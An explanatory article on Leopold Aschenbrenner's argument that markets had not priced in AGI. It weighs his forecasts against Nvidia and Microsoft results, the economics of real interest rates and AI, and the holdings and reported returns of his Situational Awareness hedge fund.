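# Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that markets underprice AGI, and the Situational Awareness hedge fund

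## What Aschenbrenner said investors were missing

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He worked on its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. By his own account, retold in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board. That June he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page series of essays on the next decade of artificial intelligence. He then started a hedge fund (a private fund that can borrow money and bet on falling prices) to invest based on the views in the essays. Much of the series deals with espionage, China and the control of powerful AI, but investors took notice of what it said about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive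 work. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would exist by 2027, and he thought almost nobody had priced this in. His test for AGI was whether an AI could do the job of an AI researcher.

An event is priced in when market prices already reflect it, so someone who merely expected it gains nothing when it happens. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $200 if it wins a large contract and $100 if it loses. If investors think the odds are even, the shares trade near $150. A buyer who agrees with those odds gains nothing on average, while a buyer with good reason to be sure of the contract makes $50 a share. Once everybody is sure, the price is $200 and the announcement doesn't change it. The efficient market hypothesis is the view that prices already reflect available information, which makes it very hard to beat the market consistently. Efficient prices can still turn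 out wrong, since $150 was a fair price at even odds whether or not the company won the contract. Aschenbrenner is therefore right about markets only if AI advances further than the prices of June 2024 allowed for.

### From trend lines to a trillion dollars a year

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with computing power. The amount used to train the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms had added about as much again. To these he adds "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work through a long task as an agent. The two growth rates alone compound to a factor of 10,000 over four years. His estimate for the four years to the end of 2027 is nearer 100,000, which needs somewhat faster growth than the trend. Either way, he expects a second jump as large as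 the one from GPT-2, which could barely string sentences together in 2019, to GPT-4, which did well in high-school exams in 2023. He argues that a jump of that size from GPT-4 could reach AGI.

For investors, the relevant forecasts are Aschenbrenner's estimates of what computing power on this scale will cost. The largest training cluster, the group of linked chips used to train one model, cost about $500 million for GPT-4. He extends the trend from there and assumes that total investment in AI doubles every year.

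| Year | Cost of largest training cluster | Its power supply | World AI investment in the year | All AI power as a share of US electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions | 100 megawatts | about $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | about $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | about $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | about $8 trillion | 100% |

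The yearly total passes $1 trillion in 2027, or about 3% of US output. Aschenbrenner points out that private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of a year's national output, or a similar 4% a year on average. This precedent is relevant to whether the money can be raised, but much less so to what investors will earn.

Aschenbrenner's argument that AI revenue will justify the spending rests on little data. OpenAI's revenue run rate (its latest revenue scaled up to a full year) had reportedly grown from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He supposes that it reaches $10 billion by early 2025 and keeps doubling every six months, which would bring it to about $100 billion by the middle of 2026. He calls this extrapolation very naive. He also uses OpenAI's growth to predict when a much larger company, such as Microsoft or Google, will first reach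 a $100 billion run rate from AI. To show that this much revenue is plausible, he imagines a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on. Beyond $100 billion, the forecast depends on AGI. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and he argues that software able to replace even a fraction of them would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

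### Who was behind the curve

Aschenbrenner argued that electric utilities and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC were underestimating demand from AI. Utilities had raised their forecast of five-year demand growth from 2.6% to 4.7%, but he thought they were "barely pricing in what's coming", given that one 100-gigawatt AI cluster would use about a fifth of current US electricity generation. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, expected its AI business to grow by 50% a year, which he considered glacial. He expected AI to need several times TSMC's entire advanced output by 2030, and feared that the company would not even try to build the necessary factories.

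The third group was the analysts who cover Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips. At the end of the chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", Aschenbrenner left readers to work out what the chapter's argument meant for Nvidia and TSMC shares. He hinted that people who understood AI had bought at much lower prices, but that it was "still not even close to fully priced in". In a footnote, he wrote that analysts at banks and brokers seemed to assume Nvidia's revenue would grow only 10–20% in 2025, to perhaps $120–130 billion. He thought it "pretty obvious" that the company would take in over $200 billion.

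These are different kinds of lag. Utilities and TSMC are businesses deciding how much to build, and a cautious power company can underestimate demand even when its shareholders don't. Only the remark about Nvidia is close to a claim about investors, but its figures are analysts' forecasts, not share prices.

### The dated forecasts against the record

Nvidia's accounts show that Aschenbrenner's own forecast in the footnote was right. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for its financial year to 25 January 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025. The forecast he attributed to analysts proved wrong even sooner than he said it would, because Nvidia (2025) had already reported $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025. It is less certain how widely analysts still held that forecast in June 2024, as he allowed that they might have revised it "very recently". Growth has since sped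 up. Nvidia (2026) reported $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier.

On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft put its AI business above $37 billion a year, up 123%. At that growth rate, the business would pass the $100 billion run rate around the middle of 2027, a year later than Aschenbrenner extrapolated. The larger figures reported for Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and for Google Cloud include ordinary computing as well as AI. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Azure had passed $100 billion for the year, and *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports September-quarter revenue equivalent to $133 billion a year. *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud* (Moyo, 2026) cites Google Cloud revenue of $24.8 billion for the June quarter, or just under $100 billion a year.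 By July 2026, Microsoft had sold over 30 million paid seats of its Copilot assistant, about a quarter of the number in Aschenbrenner's example of an Office add-on.

Investment has kept closer to the forecast. The $1 trillion figure is for 2027, so it cannot be proved wrong yet, and estimates of the total so far depend heavily on what one counts. *Nvidia's Path to $5 Trillion and Beyond*, a market commentary, quotes a Stanford institute's figure of $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024 and the research firm Gartner's figure of $1.5 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2025. Gartner's figure covers spending of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much went into building data centres. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies is a closer match. Stock Alarm, a vendor's blog and not a strong authority, puts it above $600 billion, though not all of that goes to AI. Aschenbrenner's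 figure for all AI investment in 2026 was about $500 billion. Microsoft's spending is firmer evidence. Aschenbrenner expected the company to invest upwards of $50 billion in all of 2024, and it spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter of 2026 alone, although Bishop notes that it had forecast more.

Aschenbrenner tied two further predictions to the revenue milestone. Once a technology giant reached $100 billion in revenue from AI, he wrote, the first company worth $10 trillion might follow soon, and probably also the first corporate bond sale of many hundreds of billions of dollars. Microsoft's AI business was well short of the milestone in 2026, so neither prediction is overdue on his own terms. Nvidia was the first company to reach $5 trillion, as Fortune reported, while Microsoft was worth $2.9 trillion in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft also did not need to borrow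 on the scale he had in mind, since its operations brought in $55.4 billion of cash in the June quarter, more than its $41 billion of capital spending.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reaches a similar verdict on the essays as a whole. By May 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examines had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones, such as a government takeover of the leading AI laboratories, had not. It adds that anyone who read the specialist chip press and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of the successful calls. If so, the information was public, and a believer in efficient markets would expect prices to have already reflected it.

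### "100x", and the order of the bets

Aschenbrenner talked about investing more freely than he wrote about it. On the day the essays came out, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Near the end, they discuss the investment firm Aschenbrenner was starting with money from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and from Patrick and John Collison. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said, and probably far more, because of the order in which the bets would pay off. He offered no calculation. Owning the largest companies would not produce that return, since even a rise to $10 trillion would multiply Microsoft's July 2026 value by only about three and a half. A hundredfold gain would require much smaller companies, options, borrowed money, or several good bets in a row with the winnings reinvested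 each time.

Aschenbrenner described a plan that began with Nvidia, because it alone had what he called "AI beta", a business so concentrated in AI that growth in AI moved the whole company. For example, if a company's AI sales double three times while its other sales stay flat, total sales rise more than sixfold if AI started at four fifths of sales, but only 14% if it started at 2%. TSMC had been like the second company, but Aschenbrenner saw it becoming more like the first, along with memory makers, power producers and utilities. He thought Google and its peers would become interesting only when their AI revenue neared $100 billion.

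After that, the plan reverses, because Aschenbrenner expected real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) to climb. Companies would borrow enormous sums for clusters and factories, and people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. He thought higher rates would then lower share prices by more than faster growth raised them. "At some point there's the big bond short," he said, meaning a bet that bond prices will fall, as they do when rates rise. He saw "at least a serious chance" of real rates above 10% before 2030 and wondered about buying cheap insurance against it.

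Aschenbrenner said the firm would bet on AGI and superintelligence before the end of the decade, and "if that's wrong, the firm is not going to do that well". He called not blowing up "task number one and two", and said the firm also had to be able to survive a few bad calls along the way, for example if AI stagnated for a year or revenue came late.

Patel then raised the obvious objection that if the trend lines are public and imply so much more spending than analysts expect, those analysts should be broke by now. Aschenbrenner replied that he used to believe in efficient markets, but had come to think that small groups of smart people, especially in San Francisco, could see the future before everyone else. His example was COVID, where a similar crowd saw the pandemic coming and made money by betting against the market. One remembered success is weak evidence for a general rule. The reply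 also explains less than it seems to, because prices can already reflect something most of society doesn't know if the people who do know have enough money.

### Two claims under one phrase

In the essays, "not priced in" covers two claims: that analysts underestimate what the suppliers of AI will earn, and that share and bond prices in general do not reflect the coming of AGI. Nvidia's $215.9 billion is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

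Analysts' forecasts can differ from market prices. In the example of the contract, analysts might still publish even odds after better-informed buyers had bid the shares up to $180. Nvidia's climb to $5 trillion is better evidence, since it suggests that investors as well as analysts had expected too little. But Nvidia is only one company, and its customers were buying chips to run products they could already sell.

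Revenue of that size doesn't require AGI either, because an ordinary commercial boom in AI would also have produced it. Aschenbrenner's own defense of his investment figures illustrates this. He cited a forecast by AMD, Nvidia's rival, of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, and said AMD was surely much less convinced about AGI than he was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that revenue above $200 billion was 90% likely if AGI was coming by 2027 and 60% likely if AI was merely becoming a very good business. Someone who had put the chance of AGI by 2027 at one in ten should then raise it to one in seven after seeing Nvidia's results.

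The two claims call for different trades. The first is a reason to buy shares in chip makers, while the second implies, on Aschenbrenner's own account, that interest rates would rise and most shares and bonds would fall once investors recognised the prospect of AGI. Evidence on the wider claim should therefore show up more in the bond market than in Nvidia's accounts. The essays discuss interest rates only in one footnote, which cites work by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish.

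## What interest rates say about AGI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the work cited in that footnote as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They thanked Aschenbrenner, among others, for conversations or comments on drafts, so he knew the argument well over a year before his own essays came out. An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), followed that November and was last revised in June 2026. The economists ask whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival. Their benchmark for the good outcome is growth of 30% a year.

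Economic growth of 30% is a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's test for AGI, which is whether an AI can do an AI researcher's job. An AI could meet that test years before the whole economy grew nearly that fast. Bond yields can therefore be much better evidence of what investors think AI will do to incomes and survival than of when they think AGI will arrive.

### Why expecting wealth or death should raise rates

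Most people prefer steady spending to years of plenty and years of want. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to go without today, and someone who expects to be dead has no use for savings at all. Both will save less or borrow more. Lenders then have less money to offer, and the price of borrowing it, the real interest rate, goes up. Economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

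r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and γ (gamma) measures how much they dislike uneven spending. When γ is 1, a common assumption, a person whose spending has doubled gets half as much benefit from one more dollar. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in the data behind the 2023 post never rose above 5%.

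The paper also makes the risk of extinction explicit and allows for uncertainty about growth. In the notation used here, its formula becomes:

r = −ln(βs) + γg − ½γ²V

The first term splits ρ into β, the weight people put on next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, and s, the chance that they survive the year. A lower chance of survival raises the rate. V is the variance of growth, and a higher variance lowers the rate because people save more when the future might turn out badly. News about AI could therefore lower rates if it made the future more uncertain without raising expected growth enough to offset this.

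The variance term assumes that growth rates follow a bell curve, which poorly describes an event that either happens or doesn't. Pricing a bond directly is easier for such an event. For example, with ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2% throughout, a bond that pays one inflation-proof dollar in ten years is worth 74 cents today. If growth instead jumps to 30% after year five, people will be about four times richer by year ten, so the bond is worth only 22 cents today. Investors who consider the two growth paths equally likely will pay the average, 48 cents. If humanity is extinct by year ten, the bond is worth nothing.

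| What investors expect | Price today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 74 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after year five | 69 cents | 3.7% |
| 50% chance of the same jump | 48 cents | 7.3% |
| 50% chance of extinction within the ten years | 37 cents | 9.9% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to bond yields, which would be easy to miss among the other things that move them. Low yields are good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI within ten years, but much weaker evidence that they have ruled it out.

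Chow and colleagues ran a similar calculation for 30-year bonds. They started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which implied a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone if it came. Their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% without transformative AI and 5.9% on Cotra's forecast. A 20% chance by 2043 adds only 1.1 percentage points, while a 50% chance by 2027 adds 13. That last case is close to Aschenbrenner's view if AGI brings explosive growth immediately. The actual 30-year rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, lower than the model gives even without AI, so Chow and colleagues rely on the differences between the model's results rather than their levels.

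### The cross-country evidence and the dilemma

To check whether expected growth moves interest rates, the economists used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, such as the US Treasury's TIPS, because the yields on these are already real rates. For countries without them, they took the yield on ordinary bonds and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected. The forecasts cover 89 countries over about 30 years.

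Among the inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected annual GDP growth over the next decade was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes over time, where an extra point of expected growth was associated with a rise of 0.2 to 1 point in the real rate, with an average of 0.53. Even if only that average held for a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 points.

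However, growth expectations explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The paper also excluded cases where expected growth had moved by more than half a point between surveys, so the data contain nothing close to the jump it tries to predict. A further test, using patents to show that growth expectations cause the change in rates, was unfinished in the 2023 text.

Chow and colleagues conclude from low real interest rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly wrong and real rates are far too low. In both cases AGI is not priced in, as Aschenbrenner also claims. The economists start from the efficient market hypothesis, so they treat low rates as a reason to expect a longer wait. Aschenbrenner thinks the investors are wrong, and his planned "big bond short" is the trade that Chow and colleagues recommend to anyone who agrees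 with him.

They estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of the roughly $17 trillion of Treasury debt then in private hands by about 12%, or $2 trillion, and put the loss on bonds with more than ten years to run at $1 trillion. They find it hard to believe that professional investors would overlook so much money, though they accept that someone betting against bonds might have to give up before rates rose.

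### Why share prices are a poor test

Nvidia's shares are more closely tied to AGI than government bonds are, but they can be hard to interpret. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that OpenAI's new Astra model was AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, while those of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that sells AI computing, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that stocks "are a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things".

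One of those things is human extinction, which would make every share worthless. Another is who gets the profits. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, competition could keep their margins thin, and a government might take over a firm that built AGI.

Faster growth can lower share prices by raising interest rates, because investors discount a share's future profits. In a textbook formula, the price is the yearly dividend divided by r − g, where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of dividends. Suppose that ρ is 1% and γ is 2. With growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 5%, and shares cost 33 times their dividends. With growth of 5%, the rate is 11% and shares cost only 17 times their dividends. If γ is 1, the higher interest rate and the faster dividend growth cancel out, and if γ is lower, faster growth raises share prices. Economists don't agree on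 whether γ is above or below 1.

Fear can also make AI shares expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking away much of their income. If the yearly chance of that happening is 1%, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. AI agents worked out most of the paper from Chen's outline, so it is best read as showing that the mechanism is possible. A bond that pays a fixed real sum avoids most of these problems, since its price doesn't depend on which companies succeed.

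### Objections to reading AGI off bond yields

Many readers of the 2023 post doubted that bond traders had ever considered transformative AI. One commenter argued that prices combine traders' beliefs, and that a search of trading firms' internal messages would turn up no probabilities for it. Others replied that traders have every incentive to look for important possibilities they are missing, and that SoftBank had already justified huge technology investments with a similar story. If the objection is right, it supports Aschenbrenner, because low rates are then a mistake rather than a forecast. The objection is less convincing now than it was in January 2023, because the heads of AI companies now talk publicly about growth of 10% a year.

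The commenters also argued over COVID, the example Aschenbrenner later used against efficient markets. One recalled stocking up on supplies on 6 February 2020, two weeks before US shares began to fall. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. On that reading, investors waited for evidence that the virus was spreading and reacted at once.

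Another objection is that people might not borrow and spend before a possible extinction, since they would have to repay the money if they survived. But the argument only needs them to save less, and there is some evidence that they do. Chow and colleagues cite studies from Malawi, where people saved and invested more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, or after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These are individual risks, and nobody has good evidence on how rates respond to a threat to everyone. The threat of a disaster that ruined people without killing them would probably lower rates, because people would want safe savings to fall back on. The case for higher rates doesn't depend much on extinction,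 though. In the 30-year model, raising the chance that transformative AI is fatal from 0% to 100% only moves the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The objection from new goods is harder to answer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents Nicholas Decker's argument that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If AI leads to products nobody can buy today, such as a cure for a fatal illness, a dollar may be worth more in the future than it is now. People would then save more, and rates would fall. The 2023 paper concedes much of this, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell which shows that a steady supply of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high however rich people become. In that case, beneficial AI would leave the real rate unchanged.

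If the gains from AGI go to a small elite, everyone else still has reason to save, which could keep interest rates low. Chow and colleagues answered in 2023 that the wealthy have more influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting most people. A model by the economist Caleb Maresca weakens that reply. In the version summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may end up poorer. Growth of 11% is well short of 30%, but it would still transform the economy, and bond yields would not rise beforehand.

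### Yields fell when new models came out

If investors think about transformative AI at all, yields should move when they learn something about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these releases, whereas the Ramsey rule would suggest that good news about growth raises them. Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. TIPS yields fell too. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because outside testers often had early access.

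With only 30 dates, a few coincidences could produce such a pattern. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates drawn from the same years. They also kept the real dates and shifted the series of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The figures below are corrected for the number of different bonds examined.

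| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

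The lower rows divide the releases by how the forecast for general AI moved on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases, and the fall in yields is concentrated around those. It moved later around the other 13, where yields did not change significantly. In the shorter window, releases that brought the date forward by more also tended to come with larger falls in yields. The evidence is decent for the shorter window and patchy for the longer one. Leaving out any single release makes little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios makes the result statistically insignificant.

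In the simplest model, assuming γ is 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.47 points, most of the growth of an economy expanding at 2% a year. Andrews and Farboodi find effects this large surprising and the model's assumptions implausible. In the interview with Roytburg, Halperin said he thinks releases have on average disappointed the market. That is hard to reconcile with yields falling most around the releases that led forecasters to expect AI sooner.

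Three other explanations allow yields to fall on good news. One is Maresca's account of unequal gains. The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed another, in which an AI boom enriches wealthy households that save much of what they gain, and their demand for safe assets pushes yields down. The third is that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi could partly test this one, and they found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default. They can't decide between the other explanations. None of the three readily explains why yields didn't rise after releases that moved forecasts later, although even those releases slightly raised the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040.

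These results are evidence against the view that bond investors ignore AI. But if good news about AI can lower yields, then low yields don't show that investors expect little from AI, which somewhat weakens the 2023 dilemma.

### Where real rates stand

Real rates have risen a lot since the post appeared. The 10-year TIPS auction on 23 July 2026 produced a real yield of 2.438% (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026). In mid-July, the 30-year TIPS yield was 3.05%, the highest since the Treasury brought the bond back in 2010 (Real Investment Advice, *Three percent real TIPS yields boring but valuable*, 2026). It had reached 4.40% during the bond's first run, between 1998 and 2001.

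Halperin puts the rise in real rates since 2021 at three to four percentage points. He attributes "some" of it to the largest cloud companies' capital spending, which runs at about 2% of US GDP a year, but doesn't say how much. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, he said that borrowing for data centers was probably already pushing rates up, but named monetary policy and the fight against inflation as the likely reasons for the overall rise. Such borrowing also differs from the mechanism in the Ramsey rule, because it can raise rates even if households don't expect to become rich or die soon.

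Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether news could explain the rise in the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and news about government budgets accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase. In the three-day windows around AI releases, their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, so they found no evidence that AI news had raised it. Their method would miss anything investors learned more gradually, for instance from companies' spending plans.

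An ordinary AI boom would be hard to detect in interest rates. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, and most groups in a survey he helped run expected AI to add only about half a point to growth. The 30-year rate has risen by about 1.5 points since the end of 2022. Even if AI caused the entire rise, which none of these economists suggests, the 2023 model would imply a chance of somewhat more than 20% of transformative AI by 2043. A 50% chance by 2027 would have required a rise of 13 points.

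## How the fund placed its bets and what it gained

The known holdings of Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness LP, are bets on the suppliers of AI, not on interest rates. Syz Group's *The 25-year-old who bet on AI's infrastructure* says the fund started in 2024 with about $225 million and that the Collisons, Friedman and Gross were among its early backers. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026) summarizes regulatory forms showing that the fund first took investors' money on 1 November 2024. By March 2026, its main US vehicle had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors.

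Aschenbrenner had never managed money professionally. His director of research, Carl Shulman, was an established AI forecaster who had once worked at Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an investor who asked Aschenbrenner why he didn't start a venture capital firm instead. He replied that AGI would change the economy so much that investors could capture the full gain only in the world's most liquid markets.

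A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions. It can bet that a share will fall by taking a short position, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Or it can buy put options, which give it the right to sell a share at a fixed price and so gain value when the share falls. It can also use leverage, which means investing borrowed money alongside its investors' money. A fund with $100 from investors and $400 of holdings has leverage of four. If its holdings rise by 10%, it gains 40% on its investors' money, and if they fall by 25%, it loses all of that money.

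### From bottlenecks to holdings

A shortage is very profitable for companies that already own the scarce thing. Suppose a memory chip costs $8 to make and sells for $10. If demand from AI raises the price by 40%, to $14, the profit triples. Competitors will build new factories, but that takes years, as does connecting a large data center to the electricity grid. In his 2024 interview, Aschenbrenner expected the fortunes of memory makers, power producers and utilities to come to depend on AI, as Nvidia's already did. The fund's largest disclosed shareholdings on 31 March 2026 fit that reasoning.

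| Scarce thing | Holding | Value | What the company offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Bloom Energy | $879 million | Fuel cells that generate power on site |
| Memory and storage | Sandisk | $724 million | Chips that store data |
| Computing capacity | CoreWeave | $556 million | AI computing for rent |
| Sites with power | IREN, Core Scientific, Applied Digital, Riot, CleanSpark | $1.36 billion | Facilities that can host AI computers |

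Most of the companies in the last row began as bitcoin miners, which run warehouses full of computers that compete to earn new coins. Goldman (2026) explains in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that investors now value such firms less for their mining than for their electricity and data-center space.

Two of the fund's best investments don't appear in its US filings. In November 2024 it bought shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory for AI chips. Zakomoldina (2026), in *The 24-year-old AI-Nostradamus fund is up 270%*, reports that the shares more than tripled in the first months of 2026. The fund also bought a private stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a February 2025 funding round that valued the company at $61.5 billion. By June 2026 Anthropic was valued at about $965 billion, and the stake made up roughly a fifth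 of the fund's portfolio. Because the public filings omit such holdings, they can mislead readers. Goldman, for example, had written in March that the fund was betting on electricity and computing power rather than on companies such as Anthropic.

The fund also bet against business software companies. According to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026), the fund expected AI to reduce the profits of firms that sell per-user subscriptions.

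### How to read the fund's 13F filing

Large investment managers must disclose certain US holdings every quarter on a form called a 13F. The fund's filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed $13.68 billion in holdings, up from $5.52 billion three months earlier. Put options, nearly all on chip makers and other AI hardware companies, made up $8.46 billion of the new total. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) includes them when it describes his portfolio as more than doubling in size. Without them, the total fell slightly, to $5.22 billion. Arkolith's *Situational Awareness LP* divides this into $3.86 billion of shares and $1.36 billion of call options, which give the right to buy at a fixed price and gain value when a share rises.

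The $8.46 billion is a notional value, meaning the value of the shares the options cover, not what the fund paid for them. The fund's Nvidia puts covered 9 million shares worth $1.57 billion, or about $174 each. The filing doesn't give the options' cost or the price at which the fund could sell the shares. Suppose the Nvidia puts cost $12 per share and let the fund sell at $174. The fund would have paid $108 million. If Nvidia fell to $140 by the time the puts expired, they would be worth $306 million, a profit of nearly $200 million. If Nvidia rose instead, the fund would lose only the $108 million.

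Subtracting the puts from the rest doesn't give the fund's net bet either, because an option's price usually moves less than the share's. It moves about half as much when the option's fixed price is close to the share's current price, and less when the share would have to move a long way before the option paid out.

| How to count the options | Net position |
|---|---|
| Add puts, calls and shares together, as the filing does | $13.7 billion |
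| Subtract the puts at full notional value | −$3.2 billion |
| Assume options move half as much as the shares | +$0.3 billion |
| Assume options move a quarter as much | +$2.1 billion |

The filing is therefore consistent with a bet on falling prices, a nearly neutral position or a sizable bet on rising prices. When it came out, one analyst wrote on X that Aschenbrenner "may have just called the top". More likely, he expected the owners of scarce power and storage to do better than the chip makers, and wanted insurance in case the whole sector fell. He held both puts and calls on Micron and TSMC, a combination that would pay off after a large move in either direction.

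Under the rules in the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), the filing also leaves out any short positions, shares traded only on foreign exchanges and options the fund has sold to others. If the fund had paid for its puts by selling other puts with a lower fixed price, it would have had no protection against falls below that price, and the filing would look the same. The form also omits private stakes and borrowing, so nobody can work out the fund's capital or leverage from it.

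Managers have 45 days after the end of the quarter to file. This filing became public on 18 May, seven weeks after the date of the holdings it lists, but small investors still traded on it. Shares in T1 Energy, a solar manufacturer, rose 23% in a day after the filing revealed the fund's $44 million stake.

HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP* shows a portfolio of $20.2 billion at the end of June. It no longer included any puts or calls, and more than half of it was in Sandisk and Micron. The reported total had risen by 48%, but the value of the shares alone had grown more than fivefold.

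### The reported returns

The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, and Goldman's profile later gave the same figure without a source. The Journal got most of the later figures from unnamed people, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. The exception is the 439% gain for the first half of 2026, which Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, takes from Aschenbrenner's 24 July letter to investors.

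| Period | Reported return | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 47% after fees | Press reports |
| All of 2025 | about 200% | Unnamed people |
| January to May 2026 | about 270% | Unnamed people |
| Launch to May 2026 | over 1,000% after fees | Unnamed people |
| January to June 2026 | 439% after fees | Investor letter |

The figures are consistent with one another. A fund that triples in 2025 and then multiplies by 3.7 has grown about elevenfold, a gain of just over 1,000%. The figures also imply that the fund gained about 46% in June 2026 alone, and that $1 invested at the start of 2025 had become about $16 eighteen months later. But the figures from unnamed people all come from the same newspaper report, so they don't independently confirm each other.

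### How much came from the sector, leverage and selection

The fund returned 47% in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies returned 6%, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. Vanguard calculates that in the first half of 2026 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index returned 93% and the S&P 500 returned 9%. The "Magnificent Seven", the group of very large technology companies that includes Microsoft and Google's parent, lost 1%. Choosing AI's suppliers over the technology giants therefore made a large difference to returns, but anyone who bought a chip index fund made the same choice.

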